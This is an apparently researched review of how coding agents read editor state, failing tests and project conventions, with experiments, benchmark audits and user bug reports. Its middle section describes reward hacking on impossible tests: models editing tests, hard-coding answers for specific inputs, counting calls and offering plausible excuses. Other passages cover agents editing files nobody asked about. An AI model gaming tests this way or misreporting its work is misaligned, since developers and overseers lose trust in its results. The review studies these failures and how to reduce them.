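The data strongly support only the first place in this ranking. Selected text comes second mainly because selecting is deliberate and picks out a small piece of code. It should move to first when the request refers to it, as in "fix this", because the agent then needs the selection to understand the request. The active file ranks above the cursor because an agent needs the right file before it can use a line number, and the cursor may only mark where the developer last clicked. Other open files come last because a tab can stay open long after the developer has finished with it. Going by ProCodeBench, terminal output would rank second, well ahead of view switches, although it isn't editor state in the same sense.

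In the running example, this ranking gives the edits in `auth.py` more weight than the open `payments.py`, which points to the login test. But the experiments measured recent edits, and `git diff` shows uncommitted ones, which may be a week old. Li and colleagues gave their models a timed sequence of edits, while an agent in a terminal gets a set of changes with no dates or order. The agent should check when `auth.py` last changed before giving its edits the weight that the experiments suggest.

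## Incidental state mistaken for a request in experiments and bug reports

An open tab is weak evidence of what a developer wants, because it would probably be open whatever the developer wanted. An agent that treats such incidental state as part of the request can do work nobody asked for.

Suppose the developer in the running example wants only the login test fixed. The table shows four ways the agent could misread the workspace.

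| State | What the agent takes it for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open file | The target | `payments.py` is open, so the agent rewrites the rounding code |
| Leftover TODO or commented-out code | A task | `auth.py` contains an old note about changing the session library, and the agent changes it |
| Old state | The current state | The agent reads the timeout from a saved copy of `auth.py` that the developer has since edited |
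| Visible defect | A repair to make | The agent sees the rounding test fail and repairs that too |

An agent that carries out an old TODO or repairs the rounding test is doing work outside the request. It may still have understood the workspace correctly, since somebody did plan the change and the test does fail. These errors can be hard to notice because the extra work looks like an improvement.

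*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes how to detect unnecessary edits by removing each part of an agent's patch and checking whether the task still succeeds. If the login test passes without the edits to `payments.py`, the task didn't need them. The method can't show whether the developer would have welcomed the repair. But the paper cites research in which reviewers preferred small, focused changes, and in which language models' refactorings changed a program's behavior even though its existing tests still passed. An unrequested repair can therefore do harm even when the defect is real.

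### Experiments with distracting text and code

In the best-known early experiment, Freda Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems and found that language models solved far fewer of them. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. Researchers on code completion still cite the paper, including in *AlignCoder* (2026), but the models Shi's team tested are long out of date, and a code project contains much more irrelevant material than an arithmetic problem with one extra sentence.

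More recent experiments use code. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models on questions about whole repositories and found that they performed notably worse when the questions came with irrelevant context. It warns particularly about material loosely related to the question. In the running example, `payments.py` fits that description because it belongs to the same project and probably has a failing test of its own.

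*CodeCrash* (2025) tested how models handle misleading text inside code. The researchers had GPT-4o write comments that contradicted what the code did, checked them by hand, and inserted them beside functions, loops and return statements. They also put such messages in print statements, which are harder to filter out automatically than comments. They describe models as fragile to this kind of text. The experiment is only indirect evidence of how agents treat TODOs, because its comments misdescribe the code, while an old TODO may accurately describe something the developer once meant to do.

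*Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) reports results on 2,139 Java completion tasks in which a model received five snippets from elsewhere in the project, some of them irrelevant. Training the model to make better use of such snippets raised its rate of exact matches from 10.33% to 15.33%, and a more accurate search for snippets then raised it to 26.79%. The better search added more than twice as many percentage points as the training did, though probably by supplying more useful code as well as less irrelevant code.

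Extra code doesn't always do measurable harm. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) gave a model either whole files or trimmed versions for 70 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues. With the trimmed versions, the model solved at least as many problems using 3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens, but the difference in problems solved was within the variation between runs. The researchers had already identified the places that needed changing, and irrelevant code may matter less when the model doesn't have to choose them itself.

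*When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) tested whether models mistake old code for current code, using 17 cases in which a model might see an outdated version. It removed any names that would have revealed which version was which, and checked whether the model's answer called a function the current way or the old way. The design is sensible, but 17 cases are too few to estimate how often the error occurs.

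Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, ran the experiment most like a developer's working day. They ran each of 200 tasks from 19 Python projects in two kinds of session. In one, the agent received all the task's requests in order. In the other, requests from four other unfinished tasks in the same project came between them. Each task had its own copy of the project, so the tasks shared a conversation but no files.

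Across seven agents, the success rate on the main task averaged 11.5 percentage points lower in the mixed sessions, with drops ranging from 6.0 to 15.0 points. The agents sometimes confused one task's requirements with another's or lost track of what they had already done, even though every request identified the active task by giving the path of the folder to work in. Some of the drop may have occurred because the mixed sessions were longer, not because of their content.

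None of these experiments put an unrelated file in the editor and measured whether the agent edited it. Chi and colleagues varied editor state in EDIT-Bench, but their users' requests were usually about the code they had highlighted.

### Failure categories in IDE-Bench

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with tools like those in Cursor. Each model attempted 80 tasks five times, for 6,000 runs. The study then classified the failed runs, and a run could have more than one kind of failure.

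The most common problem was premature editing, in which the agent starts changing code before it understands the project, found in 63.0% of failed runs. Thrashing, or repeatedly changing course, occurred in 28.2%, and loss of context in 27.6%. Premature editing could easily lead to editing the wrong file, which is not one of these three categories.

The 63.0% figure comes mostly from weaker models, because they failed most often. Judging by first-attempt scores, the five strongest models produced only about 11% of the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail in another way, losing context in 74.6% of its failed runs.

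Each run started with a written task description and a fresh copy of the project, so no developer's leftover tabs could mislead the agent. The results show how often failing agents acted too soon, but not how often incidental state was the cause.

### Reports from users

The most detailed public reports concern Cursor, which attaches a list of open and recently viewed files to the first message of each chat. The list contains paths and line counts but not the files' text. In *Recently Viewed Files Injected into Chats*, A_K2 describes discovering this in 2026, when new chats started to get an independent check of earlier work kept making the same mistakes as the earlier chats. The table gives five cases from the thread.

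| Request | File from earlier work | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan that is open | A closed `README.md` | Edited the README |
| Implement the plan that is open | A closed plan from the previous chat | Began working from the closed plan |
| Check version 2 of a document | Version 1, also closed | Used version 1 in the review as well |
| Create a new file | A closed file with a fitting name | Overwrote the closed file |
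| Fix 6 problems from a new website audit | A list of about 65 problems from an earlier audit | Started making changes based on the old list |

A Cursor employee replied that users could not turn the list off. The employee later suggested a standing rule telling the agent to ignore editor state unless the user explicitly referred to it. The employee also said that more reports would make it easier to prioritize adding a setting to turn the list off.

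In the README case, the agent's explanation was that the README was the only recently viewed file and that no file was open. If this matched the information the agent received, Cursor had left out the open plan, and the agent fell back on the only file listed. But a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, because it can be plausible and still have nothing to do with what happened. A_K2 had deleted the chat, so Cursor could not investigate.

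Two other reports describe agents that changed tasks in the middle of a conversation. In *Agent receives unrelated “focused file / recently viewed” context without chat isolation*, a user was investigating one customer's case and asked which problems the customer had run into and which already had conclusions. The file in focus in the editor belonged to another case, and the agent brought that case into its answer. Cursor called this expected behavior and explained that the model is told the list of focused and recently viewed files may not be relevant, but can still give too much weight to the file in focus.

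In *Is there a way to disable adding `Active Tab` to every chat?*, Texarkanine describes reading plans for future work while the agent was busy. When the agent reached a stopping point, Texarkanine sent new instructions, but the agent started on the future work because that plan was the last open tab. Cursor suggested filing a feature request. In both cases the conversation had already made the task fairly clear, so the active file should have counted for very little.

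Agents can also receive the wrong state, which even a careful model would have trouble with. *IDE Context Leak*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an assistant that took its workspace from one project and its active document from another that was open in a separate window. Dietrich, in *AI Assistant sees outdated files and attaches random files*, reports that the assistant in JetBrains' editors used old versions of files and attached unrelated ones. The reply called this a known issue, especially with the Codebase Mode setting on, and suggested turning it off.

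In another case from A_K2's thread, a user asked the agent to confirm which changes were staged. The agent's commands returned nothing, so it answered from a Git snapshot that Cursor had attached at the start of the chat. The user hadn't known that the snapshot existed, but because the agent named its source, the user could judge whether the answer might be out of date.

These reports show that the errors happen, and Cursor has confirmed one of the causes. The reports can't show how often the errors happen, because people rarely post about the times an agent correctly ignored a tab.

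### Why agents misread incidental state

One likely cause is where the state appears in the prompt. Cursor attaches its file list to the user's first message, while standing rules come earlier, in the system prompt. A model may therefore treat a file name as something the developer supplied with the request. The evidence is circumstantial. A direct test would move the same list to another part of the prompt and count the errors, but none of these reports includes one. Chang and colleagues' results do show that agents can confuse two tasks merely because they share a conversation.

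Another likely cause is that labels don't show why a file is on the list. "Recently viewed" can describe a file the developer studied for an hour or one they opened by accident. One user's list of five files from unrelated work included `.git/COMMIT_EDITMSG`, where Git keeps the text of a commit message while the developer writes it. Git often opens this file automatically, so its presence is almost no evidence of what the developer will ask for next. A label such as "opened by Git" or "last viewed yesterday, not edited" would help the agent estimate how likely the file was to be listed whatever the request was.

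Training may also contribute. If nearly every file in a model's training tasks was relevant, the model could learn that anything in the prompt is there for a reason. Outsiders can't check this for commercial models without knowing their training data. Two results are consistent with this explanation: the gain from training on the Java tasks, and Ant Group's next-edit model, which learned to make no suggestion after training that included unrelated edits. But neither experiment compared training sets that differed only in how much irrelevant material they contained.

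### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that the state may be irrelevant. Cursor already does this, and its staff acknowledge that the model can still drift to the wrong file. The warning may prevent some errors, since the reports include only the cases where it failed. Users can write a similar rule themselves, which Cursor describes as a soft nudge. A_K2 found such rules unreliable and reports that when agents were asked at the end of a session whether they had followed the rules, they usually answered "no" or "partially".

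Leaving state out of the prompt is more reliable, because a model can't misread a file name it never receives. According to Anthropic's documentation for its VS Code extension, users can stop Claude Code from receiving the open file, the selected text, or both. The workarounds Cursor suggests include closing unrelated tabs and using a separate window for each task, both of which require developers to rearrange their workspace.

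A harness can also withhold irrelevant context. Chang and colleagues built a module that gives the agent only the history relevant to the current task and a short summary of its progress. On OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, the module raised the success rate in the mixed sessions by 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points, depending on the model. This is the best measured result for any of these remedies, but it applies to conversation history, and a module for editor state would have much less information for determining relevance.

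As a compromise, the agent could fetch editor state, such as the active file, only when a request like "fix this" requires it. The model would have to recognize when to look, and the experiments above don't test whether it would.

Developers can also name the right file themselves. Cursor says that files a user mentions with `@` take priority over the automatic list. But in *Agent gets confused about context file locations, for explicitly referenced files*, a user reports that the agent occasionally edited a file of the same name in another folder, despite a direct reference to the correct one.

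Showing developers what the agent will receive also helps. Claude Code's prompt box displays the name of the open file and the number of selected lines, so a developer can notice an irrelevant file before sending the request. Cursor's list does not appear in the chat, and the user whose agent mixed up two customers' cases complained that this made the error look unexplained.

The agent can help by stating its target before it edits anything, for instance "I'll fix the login timeout test in `auth.py`". The developer can read this in a few seconds and doesn't need to answer. The user whose agent picked the wrong plan noticed only because the agent was searching an unexpected part of the project. Stating the target would have revealed the mistake sooner.

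A statement helps only if the agent then does what it said. Rombaut cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel that found agents' thoughts and actions misaligned in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, so a stated target is probably a good guide to the next edit. The statement offers less protection when the developer is away from the keyboard. It also won't reveal an extra repair that the agent decides to make later, so the agent should list its changes at the end as well.

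### Requests that depend on editor state

An agent that ignores all editor state will fail on requests such as "fix this". Cursor says it keeps its list because, without it, the agent often loses track of what the user is looking at and starts changing unrelated code. Some users complained that they had to attach the current file by hand when Cursor did not add it automatically.

In *Cursor is having trouble finding open files*, a user opened a web page from their Downloads folder and expected the agent to start there, as it previously had. Instead, the agent searched for files and often failed to find the right one. When the user opened a file on a remote server, the agent edited other files on that server. The result is the same as when an agent trusts the wrong tab, but here the agent had too little information about the editor.

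Whether to supply the active file by default depends on how often each error occurs and how much time it wastes. Suppose that 15 of every 100 requests depend on the active file, and that the agent wrongly takes it as the target in 3 of the others. If each wrong edit wastes 10 minutes, supplying the file wastes 30 minutes per 100 requests. Leaving it out also wastes 30 minutes if the agent takes 2 minutes to find or ask for the file in each of the 15 cases. Since the totals are equal at these rates, the default would help a developer who often types "fix this" but not one who reads other files while the agent works.

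The agent can do better than either default by using the selection and active file to choose the target only when the request refers to them. Recently viewed files that are now closed should get the least weight, and most of the errors in A_K2's thread involved them. One user there asked Cursor for separate switches so that people could turn off the list of recently viewed files without also turning off the active file.

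## Experiments with failing tests as statements of what is wanted

A failing test is much more precise evidence than an open file. It contains an input and the output the program should return, and running it shows what the program returns instead. Suppose the rounding test in the running example checks that the program rounds 2.665 to 2.67, and the program returns 2.66. If the developer had only typed "fix the rounding", the agent wouldn't know whether to round an amount halfway between two cents up or to the nearest even cent. The test shows that the program should round up, at least for 2.665.

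But a test records what somebody wanted when they wrote it. If the project has since adopted the even-cent rule, the error is in the test rather than the program.

### Why a test fails

A test may fail because the code contains a mistake, or because someone changed the program's behavior on purpose without updating the test. The failure may also predate the current task, in which case the developer may know about it and not want it fixed now. Some developers write a test before the code it checks, so the test is supposed to fail until the code is finished.

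Three checks help an agent tell these cases apart.

| Explanation | Test on the last commit | History | Uncommitted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current work broke the code | Passes | Test and code agreed until now | In the code |
| The test is out of date | Fails if the new behavior is already committed, otherwise passes | The code changed on purpose after the test did | In the code, or nowhere relevant |
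| The failure predates the task | Fails | An older commit may pass | Nowhere relevant |
| The developer wrote the test first | The test is missing or has an older form | The test is newer than the code | In the test, which may be untracked |

The agent can run the test on the last commit in a separate worktree. If the test passes there but fails in the developer's working tree, the uncommitted changes are probably responsible. But a test that needs an untracked file such as `seed.sql` would fail in the separate worktree only because the file is missing, so the agent should compare the error messages as well as the results.

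This check shows when the test started failing, but not whether the code or the test is wrong. The commit history may show that. If a commit from March changed the rounding with the message "use the finance team's even-cent rule", and nobody has edited the test since January, the test is probably out of date. If the rounding changed in a commit called "speed up invoice totals", the change was more likely a mistake. A message such as "cleanup" would not indicate whether the change was intended.

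Uncommitted edits show whether the developer has been working on the test, the code, or both. A new test that calls a function that doesn't exist yet is a strong sign that the developer wrote the test first, so the agent should write the function. Edits to both the test and the code suggest that the developer is partway through changing the behavior, so neither is a reliable guide to the final behavior.

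Some tests also fail only on some runs. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) evaluates tests that coding agents write from specifications (written descriptions of what a program should do). Its grader is instructed to check whether a test sleeps or waits for a fixed time, and whether other tests in the same file sometimes pass and sometimes fail. If both are true and the specification describes the behavior as asynchronous or best-effort, the grader is to attribute the failure to the test's timing unless the failure recurs reliably on replay. A login timeout test may well depend on a clock, so the agent should run it several times before editing `auth.py`.

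### Tests altered to contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests what models do when a test and a written specification disagree. It uses 103 algorithm problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 349 GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 created these disagreements by altering each task's tests in two ways. In the one-off version, it changed one expected answer, for instance from 2 to 3, so that a correct program would fail. In the conflicting version, it kept the original check and added a copy with a different answer, so the same input had to give two results.

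For the GitHub issues, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original human fix or with no fix. They could not do the same for the algorithm problems, which had no standard solutions.

The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, receiving a report of the failures after each attempt. Zhong and colleagues instructed them not to modify the tests, and to stop if they found one that contradicted the specification. A model could pass only by disobeying, so the researchers call the pass rate a cheating rate.

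GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off GitHub tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% (3 of 103) of the one-off algorithm problems. The models cheated more on the GitHub tasks whose original versions were easier, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the high rates.

Some models passed by editing the tests, and some by writing code that recognized a test's input and returned the required answer. GPT-5 satisfied one pair of contradictory checks with a value that counted as equal to any text. Some programs counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. On the conflicting GitHub tasks, more than 79% of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder came from editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods.

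A model can edit a test and still follow the specification. In one example, an altered test required that a copied object not share a class with the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition, which appears to have made the test correct again. The model broke the rule against editing tests, but its program still followed the specification. The cheating rate is therefore higher than the rate at which models took a wrong test as the definition of what the user wanted.

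Another example is closer to that mistake. The task was to make the web framework Django use the current names for two database settings instead of the old ones. The altered test required the old setting to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the code that way and explained it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task, and another model assigned to detect cheating accepted the explanation. A developer might accept it too, since projects often keep old settings working.

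### Instructions, access and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting algorithm problems. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, and GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time. Both rates stayed above 85% when the prompt left out "pass all tests", so the models apparently treated passing as the goal without being told to. The strictest prompt told them to examine the tests critically, stop if they found a faulty one, and not shape the code to pass it. It reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Performance on the unaltered problems did not differ statistically significantly between prompts.

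The prompt mattered less on the GitHub tasks, where having a way to stop had more effect, at least for the OpenAI models. In the main experiment, the harness kept returning test failures and required the models to continue, even though the instructions told them to stop. The researchers then let a model end the run by requesting human intervention.

| Conflicting GitHub tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
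|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | Not reported | 55% |
| Strict instructions and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | A much smaller drop |

A large part of GPT-5's 54% therefore came from a harness that gave it no way to follow the instruction to stop. Adding an option to stop reduced performance on the unaltered tasks by a relatively small amount. Many coding agents have a similar weakness if their harness or prompt keeps them working until every test passes.

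Limiting access to the tests also reduced cheating. When the models could not see the tests, they almost never passed the impossible versions, but they also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and was especially effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. It didn't stop models from writing code for one particular test. In a developer's workspace, read-only tests would also prevent the agent from correcting a test that is out of date.

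### Results on 2026 models

These models are now old. Results for newer models come mostly from related tests with different tasks, so the rates can't be compared with those above.

*Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the company's own test with impossible coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked the tests in 45.0% of cases, or 37.5% when a prompt told it not to. The newer Mythos Preview hacked them in 37.5% of cases, and the instruction had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 20.0%. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, do not list a comparable test.

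*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts unearned passes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It classes 36 of 49 passes by Claude Fable 5 as violations, but only 4 of 36 by Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it counts 71 of 104 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. These results show that the tendency to exploit tests can change sharply between one release and the next. They come from ordinary tasks, however, so they don't show what the models do when a test contradicts a request.

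Training probably accounts for some of these changes. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, on coding tasks that rewarded hacking. Its hacking rate on the altered algorithm problems rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, still learned to hack. Continuing to reward them for following those rules in conversation during the coding training did not lower the rate. If training rewards passing tests by any means, a sentence in the system prompt may not be enough to correct the resulting behavior.

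### Tests that reject correct solutions

ImpossibleBench made its tests wrong on purpose, while OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks show how often tests are wrong unintentionally. Each task in the audited benchmarks pairs a problem description with hidden tests, which usually come from the pull request (a proposed change submitted for review) that solved the problem.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
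|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks audited | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Tasks judged flawed | 59.4% of those audited, or 82 | 200 in a review assisted by agents, 249 in a review by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The 59.4% figure in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) applies only to a sample of hard tasks. Tests that reject correct work make tasks hard to solve, so they are overrepresented in that sample. The 16.4% figure for the whole benchmark is a lower bound because it assumes that none of the other 362 tasks is flawed. All 500 tasks had already passed a review by three experts each.

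Of the 138 audited tasks, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. In one task, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description did not mention, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide because they checked for behavior the problem description did not mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

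OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found similar faults in SWE-bench Pro, and also tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete fix. The engineers named such weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark. It explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests can be too strict for judging other solutions.

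These rates don't carry over directly to a developer's project, because the models in the benchmarks could not see the tests. An agent that could read the test for `get_annotation` would learn which name the developer had chosen, so the narrow test would be useful. A test that is too wide is a problem even when the agent can see it, because the agent would have to decide whether a developer who described one fault also wants the other two fixed.

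### When the test and the wording disagree

An agent can reasonably treat tests as the working definition of what the developer wants, because tests are more exact than a short request and the agent can run them to find out whether it has succeeded. Tests also protect behavior that the developer wouldn't think to mention. Performance dropped when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, which suggests that tests often contain information that a written description lacks.

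One argument for ranking tests below the developer's words is that many different programs can pass the same tests. Roychoudhury (2025) recalls in *Agentic AI for Software* that researchers in automated program repair met this problem before coding agents existed. Their tools produced repairs that passed the given tests but failed most others, and the remedy was to infer the intended behavior behind the tests. The developer also wrote the request for this task, and it is newer than most of the tests, which a colleague may have written years ago.

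Many apparent conflicts between a request and a test are cases where the request doesn't address the tested behavior. The grading instructions in *TestSuiteBench* require the grader to quote verbatim the sentence of the specification that shows the test's expectation isn't justified. If no sentence addresses the behavior, the grader normally classes the specification as incomplete and does not blame the test. A coding agent can do the same with a request. If the developer typed "round halves to the even cent" and the test requires 2.67, the agent can quote the words that conflict with the test, and it should follow the request. If the developer typed only "fix the rounding", nothing conflicts, and the test is the best available guide unless its history shows that it is out of date.

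"Fix the failing test" is harder because it refers to a test without describing any behavior. It can mean correcting the code so that the test passes, or correcting the test.

Suppose the login test requires a timeout after 30 seconds, and the uncommitted edits in `auth.py` change the timeout to 60. On the last commit, the login test passes but the rounding test already fails. The login failure is new, so it is more likely to be the one the developer has just noticed. If this pattern of failures is three times as probable when the developer means the login test, the earlier odds of 4 to 1 rise to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92% that they mean the login test.

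An agent that assumed that the test defines what the developer wants would change the timeout back to 30 seconds. On a branch called `fix/login-timeout`, that could undo the change the developer is making. The edit to 60 is newer evidence and suggests that the test needs updating, but it could be a mistake or a temporary value for debugging. If the agent is 60% sure that the developer wants 60 seconds, the probability that it has both the right test and the right repair is 0.92 × 0.6, or 55%. That is below the 60% threshold for an edit that takes 5 minutes to undo, so the agent should ask whether the login timeout should be 30 or 60 seconds.

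The rounding test needs no edit yet. If the history contains the March commit about the even-cent rule, the agent can report that this test was already failing and is probably out of date. Making it pass by changing `payments.py` would reverse a deliberate decision, and the request gives no reason to do so.

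## Studies of code style and branch names as evidence

An agent that has settled on the login test still has to decide how to write the fix. "Fix the failing test" doesn't specify this, so the agent has to go by the existing code, as agent makers instruct in their prompts.

### What existing code reveals

Existing code can show how a project names things, lays out its files, handles errors, chooses libraries, writes tests and divides work into commits.

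*Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) found that two developers are unlikely to choose the same name for the same thing. If the timeout in `auth.py` is named `session_ttl`, an agent is unlikely to guess that name without reading the file. Names can also vary within a project. *Improving Semantic Consistency of Variable Names with Use-Flow Graph Analysis* (2022) reports that style guides maintain surface consistency but often leave the choice of words to each developer.

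Error handling can matter more than style. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Its `encode` function catches an error that certain unusual characters cause, repairs the text and tries again. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a second way of encoding text, it left out the repair. The patch passed all 18 functional tests despite the omission.

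Code style is much better evidence of what the finished repair should look like than of which task the developer wants done. The project handles errors the same way whether the developer wants the login test or the rounding test fixed, so the likelihood ratio between those two tasks is close to 1.

### Telling a convention from an accident

A convention is a pattern that a project's developers follow consistently and still maintain. A pattern can also be an accident, written years ago, copied from elsewhere or already being replaced. How often, how recently and where a pattern appears help an agent tell conventions from accidents.

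To judge frequency, the agent has to count the places that could have followed a pattern and didn't, as well as those that did. He and colleagues built this into RepoNorm, a tool that writes a list of a project's norms before any coding task begins. For norms that nobody has written down, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a rule from a few pieces of code.
2. The tool lists the code the rule would cover, inspects all or a sample of it, and labels each piece as supporting the rule, contradicting it, irrelevant or unclear.
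3. If there are counterexamples, the model can narrow the rule once and check it again.
4. If a question remains, the tool searches the Git history, including for signs that developers have retired or replaced the pattern.

He and colleagues illustrate this with Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. Several of its functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list, which suggests a rule that every function reducing a list to one value should do the same. But for an empty list, `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string. The tool therefore narrows the rule to functions that pick one element from the list, such as `first` and `max`.

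RepoNorm also avoids counting copies as separate support. Jinja's `min` and `max` share a helper function, so their agreement reflects one decision. Similarly, a block of code pasted into ten files is weak evidence of what the team prefers.

A pattern used throughout one folder may be wrong in the next, so RepoNorm records each norm with the paths it covers. Recency shows whether a pattern is still in use, and `git log -S <text>` is a better guide to recency than a file's modification date because it lists the commits that added or removed that text.

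Even with these checks, only 86% of a sample of RepoNorm's norms were correct. An agent that glances at two neighboring files will probably make more mistakes.

### A repository halfway through a migration

Suppose the project in the running example has 40 files that call outside services. The older files use a function called `fetch_url`, and some newer ones use a class called `ApiClient`.

| | `fetch_url` | `ApiClient` |
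|---|---|---|
| Files that use it now | 30 | 10 |
| Files created with it in the past three months | 0 | 4 |
| Files switched to it in the past three months | 0 | 6 |

The team is probably abandoning `fetch_url`, even though it is the majority pattern and an agent that copied the majority would use it. If developers still chose `fetch_url` three-quarters of the time, the chance that all four new files would use `ApiClient` would be 1 in 256, assuming independent choices. One developer may have written all four, which makes the evidence weaker, but the six switched files also suggest that the team is moving away from `fetch_url`.

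The same totals can support the opposite conclusion. If the last switch to `ApiClient` happened two years ago and every file added since then uses `fetch_url`, the team probably gave up on the migration.

If all ten `ApiClient` files are in `billing/`, using the class may be a rule for that folder only. If they are spread across the project, a migration is more likely. A commit message such as "start replacing `fetch_url`" would be better evidence than any of these counts.

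In a new file, the agent should use `ApiClient`. If the developer asks for a one-line fix in a file that uses `fetch_url`, the agent should leave the existing calls alone, because converting them would be a separate task. The choice is less clear for a new call in an old file, so the agent should report which pattern it used.

Agents can also make this evidence less reliable. If one agent copies `fetch_url` into ten new files, the next agent will find ten recent uses and may conclude that the pattern is current.

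### Experiments on inferred and stated conventions

Two experiments from 2026 compare agents that had to find a project's conventions themselves with agents that received them in writing.

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, extracted 823 mandatory rules from the developer documentation of 12 open-source Python projects and wrote a program to check each one. They ran four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks based on SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the prompt gave the agent the address of the documentation and told it to look there first. In the other, the prompt told the agent to read a local file containing the rules.

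The agents broke 43.1% of the applicable rules when they had only the address. They retrieved any documentation text in only 12.6% of runs, so this condition mostly tested what they could work out from the code and what they already knew. The local file raised average compliance by 8.75 percentage points. The table shows the share of applicable rules that the agents followed in mini-SWE-agent, one of the harnesses.

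| Kind of rule | Address of documentation | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Specialized changes | 70.9% | 74.2% |
| Tests and test style | 67.4% | 71.4% |
| Documentation | 62.7% | 61.1% |
| Git and commit conventions | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Code and quality | 41.1% | 56.1% |
| Pull request and release details | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 15.3% | 26.6% |

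Stating the rules barely changed code style but greatly improved commits. Agents can see code style in every file they open, but they see commit conventions only if they read the history. Commit conventions also differ between projects, so agents can't work them out from general knowledge. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one.

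Dang and colleagues attribute the 84% for style to training, which teaches models common ways of formatting code, so the figure isn't evidence that the agents studied the code. Agents may do worse in projects with unusual styles.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on three of their makers' lighter models, using 121 tasks from six Python projects. They measured compliance with and without RepoNorm's written norms. Contribution norms cover code style and accompanying work such as tests, documentation and changelog entries, and behavioral norms cover what the program does.

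| Model | Contribution norms, without and with the list | Behavioral norms, without and with the list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% |

The agents already followed nearly all the behavioral norms, perhaps because the task usually requires it. The list helped them follow the rest. In one run without the list, Qwen 3.5 Flash passed all 171 functional tests on a Jinja task but omitted a changelog entry that the contribution guide requires. Generated documentation of how each project works, which He and colleagues also tried, made little difference to how well the agents followed contribution norms. RepoNorm's list mixes rules from contribution guides with rules inferred from code, so these scores don't show how much each kind of rule helped.

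### Stated conventions in everyday projects

Agents don't reliably follow written rules outside experiments either. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined 621 versions of instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` from 268 repositories, and 6,541 commits that agents made under them. They had a language model write scripts to check individual instructions, and could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

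On average, the agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and about a quarter had only one. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five relevant commits, most were still followed either every time or never.

Among categories with a reasonable number of instructions, Voria and colleagues found the lowest compliance, 34.0%, for rules about the development process, such as commit format and branching. Dang and colleagues found 87% compliance with commit rules, but they explicitly told their agents to read the file and then to make commits. Voria and colleagues' category had only 50 testable instructions, and its gap from other categories wasn't statistically significant once they excluded instructions with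 little evidence. In a manual check, only 71.3% of their scripts tested the instruction correctly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

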